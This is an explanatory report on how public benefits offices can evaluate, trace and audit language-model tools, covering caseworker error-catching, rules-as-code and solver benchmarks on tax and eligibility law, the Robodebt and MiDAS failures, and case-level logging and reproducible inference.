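A trial in Colorado's unemployment insurance system compared users' opinions with measured results. For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drafts follow-up questions to claimants and employers, such as why a person quit. Eight adjudicators worked on historical claims, alternating weekly between working with and without the tool. Quality reviewers then compared pairs of the resulting questionnaires without knowing who or what had written them.

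All eight adjudicators rated the tool as useful, and half believed it saved them time, but the average saving was four seconds per questionnaire, which was not statistically significant. Adjudicators spent the time they gained editing the drafts. The reviewers showed no clear preference for the questionnaires written with the tool.

Without a control group, a comparison with past practice would also have made the tool look better than it was. Reviewers preferred drafts from the model alone to the questionnaires the agency had originally sent, by 54 to 31 percent. But they also preferred what adjudicators wrote unaided during the trial to the originals, by 56 to 26 percent. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the participants may have been unusually skilled, that they had no backlog, or that they took more care because they were in a study.

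The average may hide a benefit for some staff. Two adjudicators said the tool often helped them find new topics, and reviewers strongly preferred the questionnaires these two wrote with it. Their unaided work had been weaker than their colleagues', so the tool may help less experienced staff, though two people are not enough to be sure. The tool did not cite sources, so the trial did not test whether citations help. Its results still mean that an office should not treat the favourable surveys from the asylum pilots as a sign that users make better decisions.

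### How many errors get through

How many errors caseworkers catch depends on how often they open the sources and how often they then recognise an error. In an invented example, an office's chatbot gives caseworkers 1,000 outputs, of which 150 are wrong. Caseworkers open the sources for 40 percent of both right and wrong outputs, and recognise 70 percent of the errors when they do. They check 150 × 0.40 = 60 of the wrong outputs and catch 60 × 0.70 = 42. Of the 108 wrong outputs they miss, they opened the sources for 18 and did not check the other 90.

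If caseworkers opened every source and still recognised 70 percent of the errors, they would catch 105. If they recognised every error but still opened only 40 percent of the sources, they would catch 60. With these starting figures, the office would catch more errors by making sources easier to open than by training people to read them better.

The extra time may be acceptable. If caseworkers open the sources for 40 percent of outputs, they check 400, of which 340 are correct. If each check takes an extra minute, as it roughly did in Kim's experiment, the office spends less than seven hours to catch 42 errors, or about ten minutes per error.

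The published results on caseworkers and court reviewers do not include the rates an office would need to replace the invented ones. These are how often staff open the sources of wrong outputs, and how often they then recognise the error. An overall click rate is not enough, since people might check doubtful outputs more often than others.

Kim and colleagues did measure both rates among members of the public. In the table below, "caught" means the person rejected the wrong answer.

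| | Invented rates | Rates from Kim's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 150 | 150 |
| Sources opened | 60 | about 38 |
| Caught after opening a source | 42 | about 14 |
| Caught without opening a source | 0 (assumed) | about 27 |
| Total caught | 42 | about 41 |

The totals are almost the same, but in Kim's experiment people opened no source for most of the wrong answers they rejected. Some had probably guessed or already believed something else. When no sources were available, participants rejected 19.5 percent of the wrong answers, which would be about 29 out of 150. Providing sources therefore accounted for only about 12 of the 41 rejections. An office that attributed all 41 to its citations would overstate their effect more than threefold.

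How often caseworkers recognize an error also depends on its type. Caseworkers who read only the cited passages could catch almost none of the errors where an answer leaves something out, such as the client's transport costs.

An office could measure the missing rates with closed cases, where a mistake can't affect a client. It would insert known errors, including omissions, among ordinary outputs and show the sources to a randomly chosen half of the caseworkers. The system would record which sources each person opened, and the office would count the errors each group caught and the correct outputs each group rejected. Repeating the test once the tool is routine would help, since people check more when they know someone is watching.

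## What does adding explicit rules make traceable?

A chatbot that tells the caseworker the client can deduct $15 may have missed a cost, misread the regulation or subtracted wrongly, and its written explanation may not show which. A rule-assisted model separates these steps, usually by having a language model extract the facts and an ordinary program apply the rule to them.

People wrote legal rules as programs long before language models existed. In 1986 Marek Sergot and colleagues published a version of the British Nationality Act that a computer could run, an approach now called "rules as code". Those early programs needed someone to type in the facts of each case, which a language model can now propose from the case file.

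### The deduction as a program

The rule for the client's medical deduction fits in a few lines of pseudocode, which is a simplified program written for human readers:

```
allowable_costs = medical_care + medical_transport

if age >= 60 or disabled:
    deduction = max(0, allowable_costs - 35)
else:
    deduction = 0
```

The `max` function picks the larger of two numbers. Without it, a person with $20 of costs would get a deduction of minus $15, which would increase her countable income. For the client, the program runs as follows:

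| Step | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add the allowable costs | 50 + 40 | 90 |
| Check age or disability | 62 is at least 60 | true |
| Subtract the threshold | 90 − 35 | 55 |
| Take the larger of 0 and 55 | 55 | deduction of $55 |

This record of the steps and their values is called a trace. The steps in it certainly produced the $55, whereas the reasoning that a language model writes out may not be what produced its answer. If the threshold rises to $40, the office changes one number, and the program cannot keep using $35 from memory.

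Now suppose the language model overlooks the $40 transport receipt. The program receives $50 for medical care and $0 for transport, confirms the client's age, subtracts $35 and returns a deduction of $15. Every step in the trace is valid, and rerunning the program will give the same result. The error occurred before the program applied the rule, so a reviewer can find it only by comparing the inputs with the file.

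That comparison is easier when each cost has its own input. Transport does here, so a reviewer sees a zero where the file has a $40 receipt. If the program took only a total for medical costs, she would see $50 and might not wonder what was missing. It also helps if the program treats an unchecked cost as "unknown" and stops, instead of treating it as zero.

### Who writes the rules

In the simplest arrangement, people write the rules as a program and a model extracts the facts. The office checks the program once, before anyone uses it. For each case, the reviewer has the extracted values, ideally each linked to its source document, and a trace of the calculation. She can check the $50 and the $40 against the receipts without having to interpret the regulation again.

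In a second arrangement, a model drafts the rules from the legal text and people check them. Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, describe a system in which a model translates a text once into a diagram of linked rules that a computer can run. Each case then produces a trace that a reviewer can follow on the diagram. They report near-perfect consistency and savings of over 90 percent in computing costs when there are many cases. However, a mistake in the translation would affect every case, even if the results were consistent, so the reviewer also needs to know which passage each rule came from and who approved it.

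Some experimental systems have the model write a new program for each case, with no human check. These programs also leave traces, but the reviewer has to check the rules in every case because two clients with the same facts could get different rules.

In the third arrangement, the model answers on its own and the office uses the rules to test the answer. If the chatbot proposes $15 and the program calculates $55, the office sends the case to a person. The office can test the reasons in a decision letter the same way. Only the program's result comes with a trace, so the office can see that the chatbot is probably wrong but not how it arrived at $15. The test also works only if the chatbot and the program get their facts separately. If both use a list of costs that omits transport, they will agree on $15 and the test will miss the error.

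### Tax cases with a solver

In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026) compared these arrangements on 100 invented US tax cases from SARA, a public dataset that also includes nine sections of the federal tax code. The dataset's creators edited the sections to remove ambiguity and translated them by hand into Prolog. Prolog is a programming language in which people state facts and rules, and software called a solver searches for the answer that follows from them.

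Each model calculated the tax in three ways: answering directly from the text, writing a Prolog program with both the rules and the facts, and translating only the facts for a solver that already had the human-written rules. For the third method, it also saw translations of five similar cases. An answer had to match the correct tax to the nearest dollar. If a program failed to run properly or took more than ten seconds, the researchers counted this as a refusal to answer.

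| Model | Method | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Direct answer | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| o3 | Model writes rules and facts | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| o3 | People write rules | 81 | 13 | 6 | $60 |
| GPT-5 | Direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| GPT-5 | Model writes rules and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| GPT-5 | People write rules | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |
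| GPT-4.1 | Direct answer | 48 | 52 | 0 | $533 |
| GPT-4.1 | Model writes rules and facts | 39 | 31 | 30 | $229 |
| GPT-4.1 | People write rules | 87 | 8 | 5 | $248 |

Writing its own rules helped o3 but not GPT-5, which gave 23 fewer correct answers, although its wrong answers also fell from 24 to 13. When people wrote the rules, all three models got at least 81 cases right. GPT-4.1 did slightly better than the other two, even though it doesn't reason at length before answering. Translating facts into a fixed format may not need such reasoning, so an office might be able to use a faster model for this step.

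A refusal is useful because it sends the case to a person. But it only means that the program failed to produce a usable result. Of the 90 programs that o3 wrote and the solver could run, 15 gave the wrong tax, and a user would have had no warning.

The cost estimates assume that the organisation running the system pays for its mistakes. A refusal costs $270, what the average American spends on filing a tax return. If the system overstates the tax, the cost is the overpayment. If it understates the tax by more than $5,000 or 10 percent of the amount due, whichever is larger, the cost is a penalty of 20 percent of the shortfall. For someone who owes $20,000, an answer of $21,000 costs $1,000, an answer of $12,000 costs $1,600, and an answer of $17,000 costs nothing, although it is further from the correct amount than $21,000 is.

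A few large errors can account for most of the estimated cost. With human-written rules, GPT-4.1 got one more case right than GPT-5, but its estimated cost was about fifteen times as high, with a margin of error of $342. The estimates also leave out the work of writing the rules. A benefits office would need a different formula, because even a small error in a monthly benefit can leave a household short of food.

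Jurayj and colleagues also tested a version of the third arrangement, in which the system accepted a model's direct answer only if the program with human-written rules gave the same amount. With GPT-4.1 this gave 47 correct answers, no wrong ones and 53 refusals. With GPT-5 it gave 71 correct answers, 5 wrong ones and 24 refusals. Agreement between the two methods is thus good evidence that an answer is correct, but in five cases they agreed on the wrong tax. The same model read the facts for both methods, so it may have made the same mistake twice.

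### Changing the numbers in the law

The SARA dataset has been public since 2020, so models may have learned some of its answers during training, a problem called contamination. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, looked for it by showing models an original SARA case among reworded versions and asking them to pick the original. A model that does this much more often than chance has probably seen the case before. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the lowest estimates ranged from 24.5 for GPT-4o to 90.5 for Gemini 3 Pro.

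They then changed the amounts in the cases by up to 30 percent, and also changed numbers in the tax rules. In the solver version, the model translated only the facts. People had written the original rules, and the researchers updated them to match the changed text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for GPT-5. For the last row, the researchers only reworded the cases.

| Task | Direct, original | Direct, changed | Solver, original | Solver, changed |
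|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a claim that requires calculation | 98 | 73 | 95 | 95 |
| Calculate the exact tax | 80 | 74 | 83 | 89 |
| Judge a claim without calculation | 90 | 90 | 81 | 82 |

The fall from 98 to 73 percent suggests that GPT-5 had memorised some answers, but the new questions may also have been harder. The researchers created false claims by raising or lowering the correct tax by 1 to 5 percent, and these are hard to reject without an exact calculation. When GPT-5 had to calculate the tax itself, its accuracy fell by only six points. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the claims rose from 80 to 84 percent. Contamination probably inflates the scores of direct answers on this dataset, but the 25-point fall does not reliably measure how much.

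The solver's results stayed steady because the researchers had already put the new numbers into the program, so the model didn't have to adapt to the new law. This is still an advantage for an office whose thresholds change every year.

Direct answers were better when a claim needed no calculation, such as whether someone is a dependant. To use the solver, the model had to fit the case into categories the programmers had chosen, and it may have lost details it could use when answering directly. An office could reasonably use a program to calculate the client's deduction and a cited answer to determine who belongs to her household.

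### Which step goes wrong

SARA uses the same rules in every case, whereas caseworkers often have to find the right rule first. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks on federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. The models could answer directly or write a program containing both the rules and the facts.

On small sets of 28 to 80 tasks that the researchers chose for their difficulty, the best model got 44.4 percent of the tax amounts right. The best score on housing law was about 47 out of 100, on a measure that weights "yes" and "no" questions equally. The study included GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and newer models may do better.

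Programs helped far more in some areas than in others. On baggage fees, o3 got 38 percent right when it answered directly and 91 percent when it wrote programs after seeing examples. On immigration appeals, GPT-5.1 scored 72 with direct answers and 66 with programs, but that comparison used only 28 appeals, so the difference could be due to chance.

The researchers also compared faulty programs with correct ones to see where the errors came from. They used tasks that three OpenAI models had failed on every attempt. The figures below are for programs the models wrote without seeing examples.

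| Area | Wrong rule | Wrong facts | Wrong calculation | Programming error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax amounts | 35% | 52% | 13% | 0% |
| Baggage fees | 12% | 6% | 75% | 7% |
| Immigration appeals | 77.3% | 0% | 0% | 22.7% |
| Housing law | 93.5% | 0% | 0% | 6.5% |

In the tax cases, 87 percent of the failures involved the wrong rule or the wrong facts, so the program was bound to fail even if it calculated correctly. The client's missing transport receipt is an error in the facts. In housing law, most programs applied the wrong provision or misread its conditions, so their traces would show the wrong rule applied validly.

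The immigration results provide little evidence about extracting facts from a real file. The researchers had a model write a short account of the facts in published appeal decisions, which people then revised. Someone had therefore already sorted the relevant facts from the rest, which is much of the work in an asylum case.

Letting the model search the law while it works might help it choose the right rule. In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (2026) tried this on the hard tasks from the same benchmark. Searching improved the best results, but weaker models often did worse on numerical tasks and used far more computing.

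### Exceptions to exceptions

Some rules have exceptions that other exceptions cancel. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on such rules, including an invented law for spacecraft crews. A crew member needs a pilot's licence and at least 500 flight hours. People aged 60 or over are exempt from this requirement, except on orbital missions, and anyone with at least 1,000 hours is exempt regardless of age or mission. A program can express the exemptions in one line:

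```
exempt = (age >= 60 and not orbital) or flight_hours >= 1000
```

A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence is exempt because the second condition is true. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this applicant in all three runs. Telling Opus to consider each exemption separately reduced its wrongful rejections across 68 spacecraft cases from 7 to 4, but Opus then wrongly accepted 20 applicants.

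The paper comes from Aethis, a company that develops an engine for running such rules and so has a commercial interest in the results. Simpson and colleagues report that the engine was right in all 225 of their test cases. But they scored it against answers from the benchmark's own formal rules, which the engine was running. The perfect score therefore shows that the engine carried out those rules correctly, not that the rules matched the law, a limit they acknowledge. They also report that the engine was more accurate than three leading models on 949 cases from LegalBench, an independent set of legal tasks. This is better evidence, although much of GPT-5.4's disadvantage came from the format of the prompt.

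The models' scores also changed between March and April, although their names did not. Opus 4.6 rose from 61 to 67 correct spacecraft cases out of 68, while Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. The paper attributes such changes to unannounced updates by the suppliers. Problems with the tests may also have contributed, since the authors corrected one model's score after a setting cut off its answers and withdrew another result that they could not reproduce. In either case, an office that tested a chatbot in March could not assume the same accuracy in April, whereas a stored program would have stayed the same until someone changed it.

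### Turning benefits policy into code

Someone has to write the program, and a model may be able to do part of that work. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes experiments with GPT-4o that a Georgetown University team published in 2025.

In one experiment, GPT-4o filled in a template of SNAP rules for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. When it relied on its training, it got every income and asset limit wrong. When it could search the states' policy documents, it got nearly every category completely right. The exceptions were the certification period in Georgia, deductions in Pennsylvania and the monthly allotment in Texas. The Georgia documents didn't include the certification period, and the model filled in a wrong value instead of leaving the space blank.

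In a second experiment, the team asked GPT-4o to write a complete program to decide whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia must register for work. They gave it the relevant policy text, so it did not have to find the rule. With short instructions, GPT-4o wrote a program that used the applicant's school status without ever collecting it, and the program crashed. Detailed instructions produced the best program, but its results were only partly correct.

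Errors accumulated when the work was done in stages, with a summary first, then pseudocode and finally the program, although the team had expected this to give better results. The summary classed people aged 51 to 59 as required to register, but omitted that they could be exempt if they were medically unfit or caring for a child under six. The pseudocode then exempted all carers, without checking whether they cared for a young child or an incapacitated person, and the final program did not run.

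A program that runs with a small mistake is more dangerous than one that crashes. Suppose a model drafts the deduction rule with `age > 60` instead of `age >= 60`. The 62-year-old client still gets her $55 deduction, so a reviewer who checks only her case will find nothing wrong, but every applicant aged exactly 60 who isn't disabled will lose the deduction. To catch mistakes like this, the office should run the program for people aged 59, 60 and 61, and for costs of $34, $35 and $36.

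The people who choose these test cases need to know the policy, because a programmer may not know that an exemption exists. The Georgetown team had no standard test cases from policy experts, so it assessed the programs by reading them. Its findings are useful examples of what can go wrong, but an office cannot use them to estimate how often a current model would make such mistakes.

Anyone who wants to check the program also needs access to it. According to the report, no US government agency had made its eligibility code open source. If an office keeps its code private, its auditor can still follow the client's deduction line by line, but an adviser helping her appeal may see only the result.

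### Missing exceptions, new law and matters of judgement

Even the short program for the client is incomplete. It would give her a $55 deduction in a state with a flat medical deduction of $135, because it leaves out that exception. It also has no dates, so if the threshold changed, it would use the new figure even when correcting a benefit from an earlier month. The office therefore has to keep each version of the rule with the dates it covers, and record which version it used in each case.

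Other parts of the law are hard to code because they require judgement. The federal regulation allows only the "reasonable" cost of medical transport. If the client took a $40 taxi when a bus would have cost $4, someone has to decide whether her health or the lack of a suitable bus made the taxi reasonable. The program simply adds the $40, so someone has to make that decision beforehand.

SNAP's work rules raise a similar problem because a person who leaves a job may keep her benefits if she had "good cause". A programmer can list common reasons, such as illness or losing childcare, but no list will cover every situation. The office could ask a language model whether the person had good cause and pass its answer to the program. The trace would then show `good_cause = false` and every later step, including the loss of benefits, but the most important step, how the model weighed the person's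 circumstances, would be opaque.

It is safer for the program to stop at such a question and ask the caseworker, who records her answer and her reasons. The results on SARA don't show how well a model would handle these questions, because the dataset's creators removed the ambiguity from the law before testing.

### An unlawful rule that gave reproducible results

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which did not depend on a language model, shows that a rule can be explicit and repeatable but still unlawful. The Department of Human Services developed it to recover supposed overpayments from people who had received benefits since the 2010–11 financial year. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, the scheme spread many people's income evenly over the year and based their debts on the difference between this average and the income they had reported while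 receiving payments.

Consider an invented recipient who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses his job. He receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights and correctly reports that he has no income. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$100. The averaging rule produces a debt in four steps:

1. His annual income is 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000.
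2. Spread over 26 fortnights, this is A$1,000 a fortnight.
3. An income of A$1,000 would reduce his benefit by (1,000 − 100) × 0.50 = A$450.
4. Over the 13 fortnights on benefits, the supposed overpayment is 13 × A$450 = A$5,850.

He owes nothing, because he had no income in any fortnight for which he received the benefit. But the annual income and the arithmetic are correct, and anyone who repeats the calculation will get A$5,850. If he had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year and reported none of it while on benefits, the same calculation would have found a real overpayment. The method cannot distinguish these two cases, because the annual total does not show when he earned the money.

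According to the terms of reference for an expert's *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, income averaging assumes that income varies little between fortnights. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, the expert explains that this is unlikely for many people without standard full-time hours. The assumption is a particular problem for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, so a single tax year can include months of study and months of work.

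The summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* concludes that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion for more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the government then announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging.

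The word "solely" matters because an office could still use the gap between average and reported income as a reason to ask for payslips, much as it might use a risk score to choose files for review. In her preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, Commissioner Catherine Holmes criticises using averaging "without other evidence" to determine entitlement. Payslips would have shown that the invented recipient earned nothing while he was on benefits.

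An explicit rule makes this kind of error easier to prove. A lawyer who sees that the office divided annual income by 26 can argue that the method is wrong for everyone with irregular earnings, without investigating a complex model. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, numerous tribunal decisions rejected the use of averaging, but the scheme continued until 2019. The government did not act on those decisions for the other people affected.

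Michigan's unemployment agency made a related mistake between 2013 and 2015. Its MiDAS system compared claimants' information with employers' records and automatically accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The state later reviewed many of the automated findings and reversed most of them. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, which a program cannot establish by comparing two amounts, because a mismatch can also result from a typing error or a misunderstood question.

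## What must be logged to reconstruct a single case?

In the running case, the rule program's trace shows that it received $50 for medical care and $0 for transport, but not what happened to the $40 receipt. To find that out, a reviewer needs a record of the steps before the program ran. She also needs a record of the steps after it ran, because a caseworker looked at the $15 deduction and approved it.

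*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that after an error, organisations often can't establish which version of a model was running or who had approved it. The relevant records may be spread across engineers' tools, configuration files and emails. A case-level log puts those that concern one client in one place.

### The fields of a log

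| What to record | What a reviewer can establish from it |
|---|---|
| Documents as the office received them, with dates | Whether a fact was in the file before the decision |
| Text that the software read from each document | Whether the software misread or lost a page |
| The prompt, the settings and all the text sent to the model | What instructions and material the model had |
| Exact versions of the model and the rules | Which other cases the same fault may affect |
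| Retrieved passages, with their text and date | Whether the search found the right rule in the right version |
| The raw output and the facts extracted from it | Whether an error came from the model or from later software |
| What the caseworker saw and opened | Whether she had the evidence in front of her |
| What she changed and decided, with her reasons | Which parts of the result came from a person |

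The raw output is the model's text before other software shortens or rearranges it. If the model wrote "page 2 is not a medical bill" but the software displayed only the totals, the caseworker never saw that remark, and a copy of the screen would not contain it.

The log must record the exact version of the AI system used. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which is about AI systems that write software, warns that one display name can stand for different model versions, sessions or permissions. A benefits office log that names only "the document reader" would be ambiguous in the same way.

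Often no single organisation holds all of these fields. The supplier may have the model version and the raw output, while the office has the receipts and the decision. Ojewale and colleagues therefore propose shared identifiers, so that a reviewer can match the organisations' records. They also propose recording who approved each change to a model or prompt, and on what conditions. A case record doesn't have to repeat the approval if it gives the prompt's version number and the office keeps the approval under that number.

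### The client's record

This invented record covers the client's deduction. The full log would contain the complete texts, which the table shortens.

| Time, 9 March 2026 | Entry |
|---|---|
| 10:02 | Client uploads `receipts.pdf`, two pages. Office saves a copy. |
| 10:03 | Text read from page 1: "Clinic, February, $50.00". From page 2: "Rides to clinic, February, $40.00". |
| 10:03 | Both pages go to the model (version of 15 January 2026, temperature 0) with prompt version 7: "List the amounts billed by medical providers, as medical care or transport." |
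| 10:03 | Raw output: medical care 50, transport 0. |
| 10:03 | Rule program, version 4, receives 50 and 0 and returns a deduction of $15. |
| 10:04 | Search returns the $35 rule from the federal regulation. Log saves the text and its date. |
| 10:05 | Screen shows "Medical care $50, transport $0, deduction $15" above the passage. |
| 10:06 | Caseworker opens page 1 of the receipts. |
| 10:07 | Caseworker accepts the figures unchanged and approves $15. |

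In June the client complains, and a reviewer reads the record backward from the last entry. The caseworker changed nothing, so the $0 for transport did not come from her. The rule program calculated correctly from the numbers it received. The model's raw output already left out transport costs, although the text it was sent included the $40. So the model missed the $40 when it extracted the amounts.

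The record also suggests a reason, since the prompt specified amounts billed by medical providers and a transport company is not one. The caseworker opened only the first page of the receipts, so she did not see the second.

Suppose the office had stored only the final output, a deduction of $15. If the receipts were still in the file, the reviewer could compare them with the regulation and correct the deduction to $55. But she could not tell how the mistake had happened, because several causes could have produced the same $15. The client might have sent the second page after the decision. The scanning software might have failed to read it, or the system might have cut the file off after page 1. The model might have left out the receipt, the rule program might have dropped the amount, or the caseworker might have deleted it because she thought the rides were not medical.

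If the prompt was at fault, every client with transport receipts may have lost part of her deduction since the office introduced version 7. The reviewer can use the log to list those cases. Otherwise she would have to reopen every file with a medical deduction, without knowing how far back to go.

### Reading, replaying and changing an input

The reviewer found the missing receipt by reading the record, without running any software. This works even if the supplier has since withdrawn the model. But from reading alone, the reviewer has only inferred that the prompt was the cause.

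If the reviewer replays the extraction and the model leaves out the transport again, she knows the omission can recur. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes replay from asking a model to explain an earlier decision, because the model may invent the explanation.

To test her suspicion about the prompt, the reviewer has to change it and leave everything else the same. She could replace "billed by medical providers" with "paid for medical care or for transport to it". Since the output may vary between runs, she should run each wording several times. If the model found the $40 in 1 of 20 runs with the old wording and 19 of 20 with the new, that would be strong evidence that the wording matters for this file. She would still have to test the new prompt on other files before the office relied on it, because it could make the model include costs that don't count.

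### Why a replay can give a different output

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one. At temperatures above 0, the choice is partly random. The software can repeat its random choices if it starts from the same number, called a seed, so the log should include both the seed and the temperature.

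The same prompt can produce different outputs even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes most of this variation to the way servers group requests.

Because computers round numbers, the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds the first 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230. The second 4 is lost in the same way, so the total is 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,230 gives 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Real computers keep more digits, but small differences can still occur.

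A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software may split long sums differently depending on the batch size, so the client's receipts could produce slightly different probabilities on a busy morning than on a quiet evening. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a fixed seed doesn't prevent this, because it controls only the random choice of tokens and not the arithmetic behind their probabilities.

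Most of these rounding differences are too small to matter. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny change can make the model choose the other one and continue from there. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports significant differences in responses after changes in batch size or in the number or version of the graphics processors (GPUs). Models that reason at length were the most affected, because a rounding difference in the first few tokens could lead to a different line of reasoning.

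*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation in token probabilities was negligible for those close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. If this carries over to casework, a model should read a clearly printed amount the same way each time, but may give different answers on whether an unusual receipt counts as medical. The outputs that reviewers most want to replay could then be among the hardest to reproduce.

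### Making inference reproducible

Engineers can remove the effect of batch size by making the software add numbers in the same order however many requests it is handling. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such software in 2025. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), it produced identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs but reduced how much text the server could process by about 61.5 percent.

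LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a faster version of deterministic inference for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. The developers sent prompts to an 8-billion-parameter model in batches of varying composition. In 50 trials, one prompt produced 18 different outputs in the normal mode, while every prompt produced only one in the deterministic mode.

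LMSYS reports an average slowdown of 34 percent for the deterministic mode, but that average leaves out one of the three sets of routines the developers timed, which was about 48 percent slower. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and for work that has to be reproducible. When the post was published, the mode did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

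An office could limit the overhead of reproducible generation by using it only for outputs that enter a decision. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* describes the LLM-42 project, which enforces reproducibility selectively, so the overhead is roughly proportional to the share of requests that need it.

But the office has to choose this mode before the model produces the output. If the March extraction ran in the normal mode, deterministic replays in June will all give the same result, but it may differ from the March result. The hardware and software also have to stay the same, because even deterministic calculations can give different results on another GPU or software version. An office that rents a model usually can't control any of this and has to ask the supplier whether it offers such a mode.

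### Retired models and changed pages

A replay is impossible if the recorded model no longer exists. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a campaign group's critique of the Home Office's asylum tools, claims that Microsoft's Azure service regularly replaces model versions and that the tools' behaviour may change without the department's knowledge. The group does not document such a change in an asylum case, but the concern is reasonable because Simpson and colleagues' scores changed within a month for models that kept the same names.

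If the supplier has only a newer model, rerunning the March receipts shows only how that model handles them. It may find the $40, which would help future clients but would not explain the old error. An office that runs an open model on its own computers can keep the model's files. Other offices can ask for a contract that guarantees a fixed version and advance notice of its withdrawal, so that staff can rerun disputed cases while that version is still available.

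Policy pages also change. If the log stores only a link to the state manual, a reviewer who opens it in June may blame the model for ignoring a sentence that was not there when the model ran in March. The office should save the selected passages in the case record. It can also record the manual's version number there and store each version once, with the dates it was in force, instead of copying the manual for every client.

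Search results can change even if the documents don't, because a new embedding model may rank the passages differently. If the log includes the retrieved passages, the reviewer can test the language model on exactly what it received in March without rerunning the search.

### What even a complete log can't explain

The client's record contains the model's full input and output, but not the reason the model left out the $40. The experiment with the prompt comes closer to a reason, since it shows that different wording would probably have changed the output. But the reviewer still can't see how the model got from "billed by medical providers" to a zero, or reliably predict how it will treat a receipt from a hospital that runs its own minibus.

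The same is true of a risk score. A log can hold every feature value and the resulting score of 0.78, but if the model is opaque, a reviewer still can't follow the calculation. Logging is therefore most useful for methods whose steps a person can already check. In the running case, the log links the rule program's inputs to the receipts, and the reviewer can check both.

Records of what people did have a similar gap. If the log shows that the caseworker opened page 2 for four seconds, the reviewer still can't tell whether she read it. If she opened it and still accepted the $0, the reviewer would have to ask her why, and by June she might not remember. A short reason written at the time is better evidence than the click, but if the office requires one for every accepted figure, caseworkers will soon write little more than "checked" or "OK".

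### Sensitive data, access and tampering

A detailed log copies some of the most private parts of a case file. The client's record shows where she receives treatment and what she pays. A log of an asylum summary could include the applicant's whole account of persecution, and a leak could endanger relatives who stayed behind.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests setting rules for each field, so that an organisation can restrict access to some, encrypt others and permanently remove secrets such as passwords. If too much is removed from a casework log, a reviewer can't reconstruct the case. The reviewer could have found the missing receipt without the client's name, but not without the amounts. Where the case file already preserves the original document, the log can refer to it instead of storing a second copy. The office must then make sure nobody deletes or replaces the document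 while the log still refers to it.

Different people also need different parts of the record. A supplier's engineer investigating prompt version 7 needs its wording and outputs, with names removed. An adviser helping the client appeal needs the client's complete record, including the parts the supplier holds.

Data that the office has deleted can't leak, but the office may need it if a client appeals months after a decision or if someone finds an error in a prompt even later. The retention period should therefore cover at least the time allowed for appeals and corrections. The office could delete bulky or sensitive material first and keep the version numbers longer, since they are enough to list the cases affected by an error.

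A log is also weak evidence if the people it concerns can alter it. Ojewale and colleagues call for a store that accepts new entries, allows no changes to old ones, and makes any tampering detectable. A common method gives each entry a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. If someone later changed the client's transport costs from 0 to 40, the codes would no longer match. A person who controlled the whole log could recalculate every code, so somebody outside the office should hold a copy of the latest one. These measures can reveal later changes, but they can't show that an entry was true or complete when the system wrote it.

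### Logs that nobody reads

An office can pay for all this logging and still be unable to reconstruct a case. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that most mid-sized companies have data retention policies but often lack proof that these cover their AI systems and that someone knows how to retrieve the records. An office can test its own log by picking a closed case at random and asking a member of staff to reconstruct it.

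The fields have to be searchable because nobody has time to read every record. Once the reviewer suspects prompt version 7, she can search for cases where the model returned $0 for transport although the receipts contain words such as "ride", "taxi" or "fare". This would find clients who lost part of their deduction and never complained. Screenshots would contain much of the same information, but someone would have to open each one.

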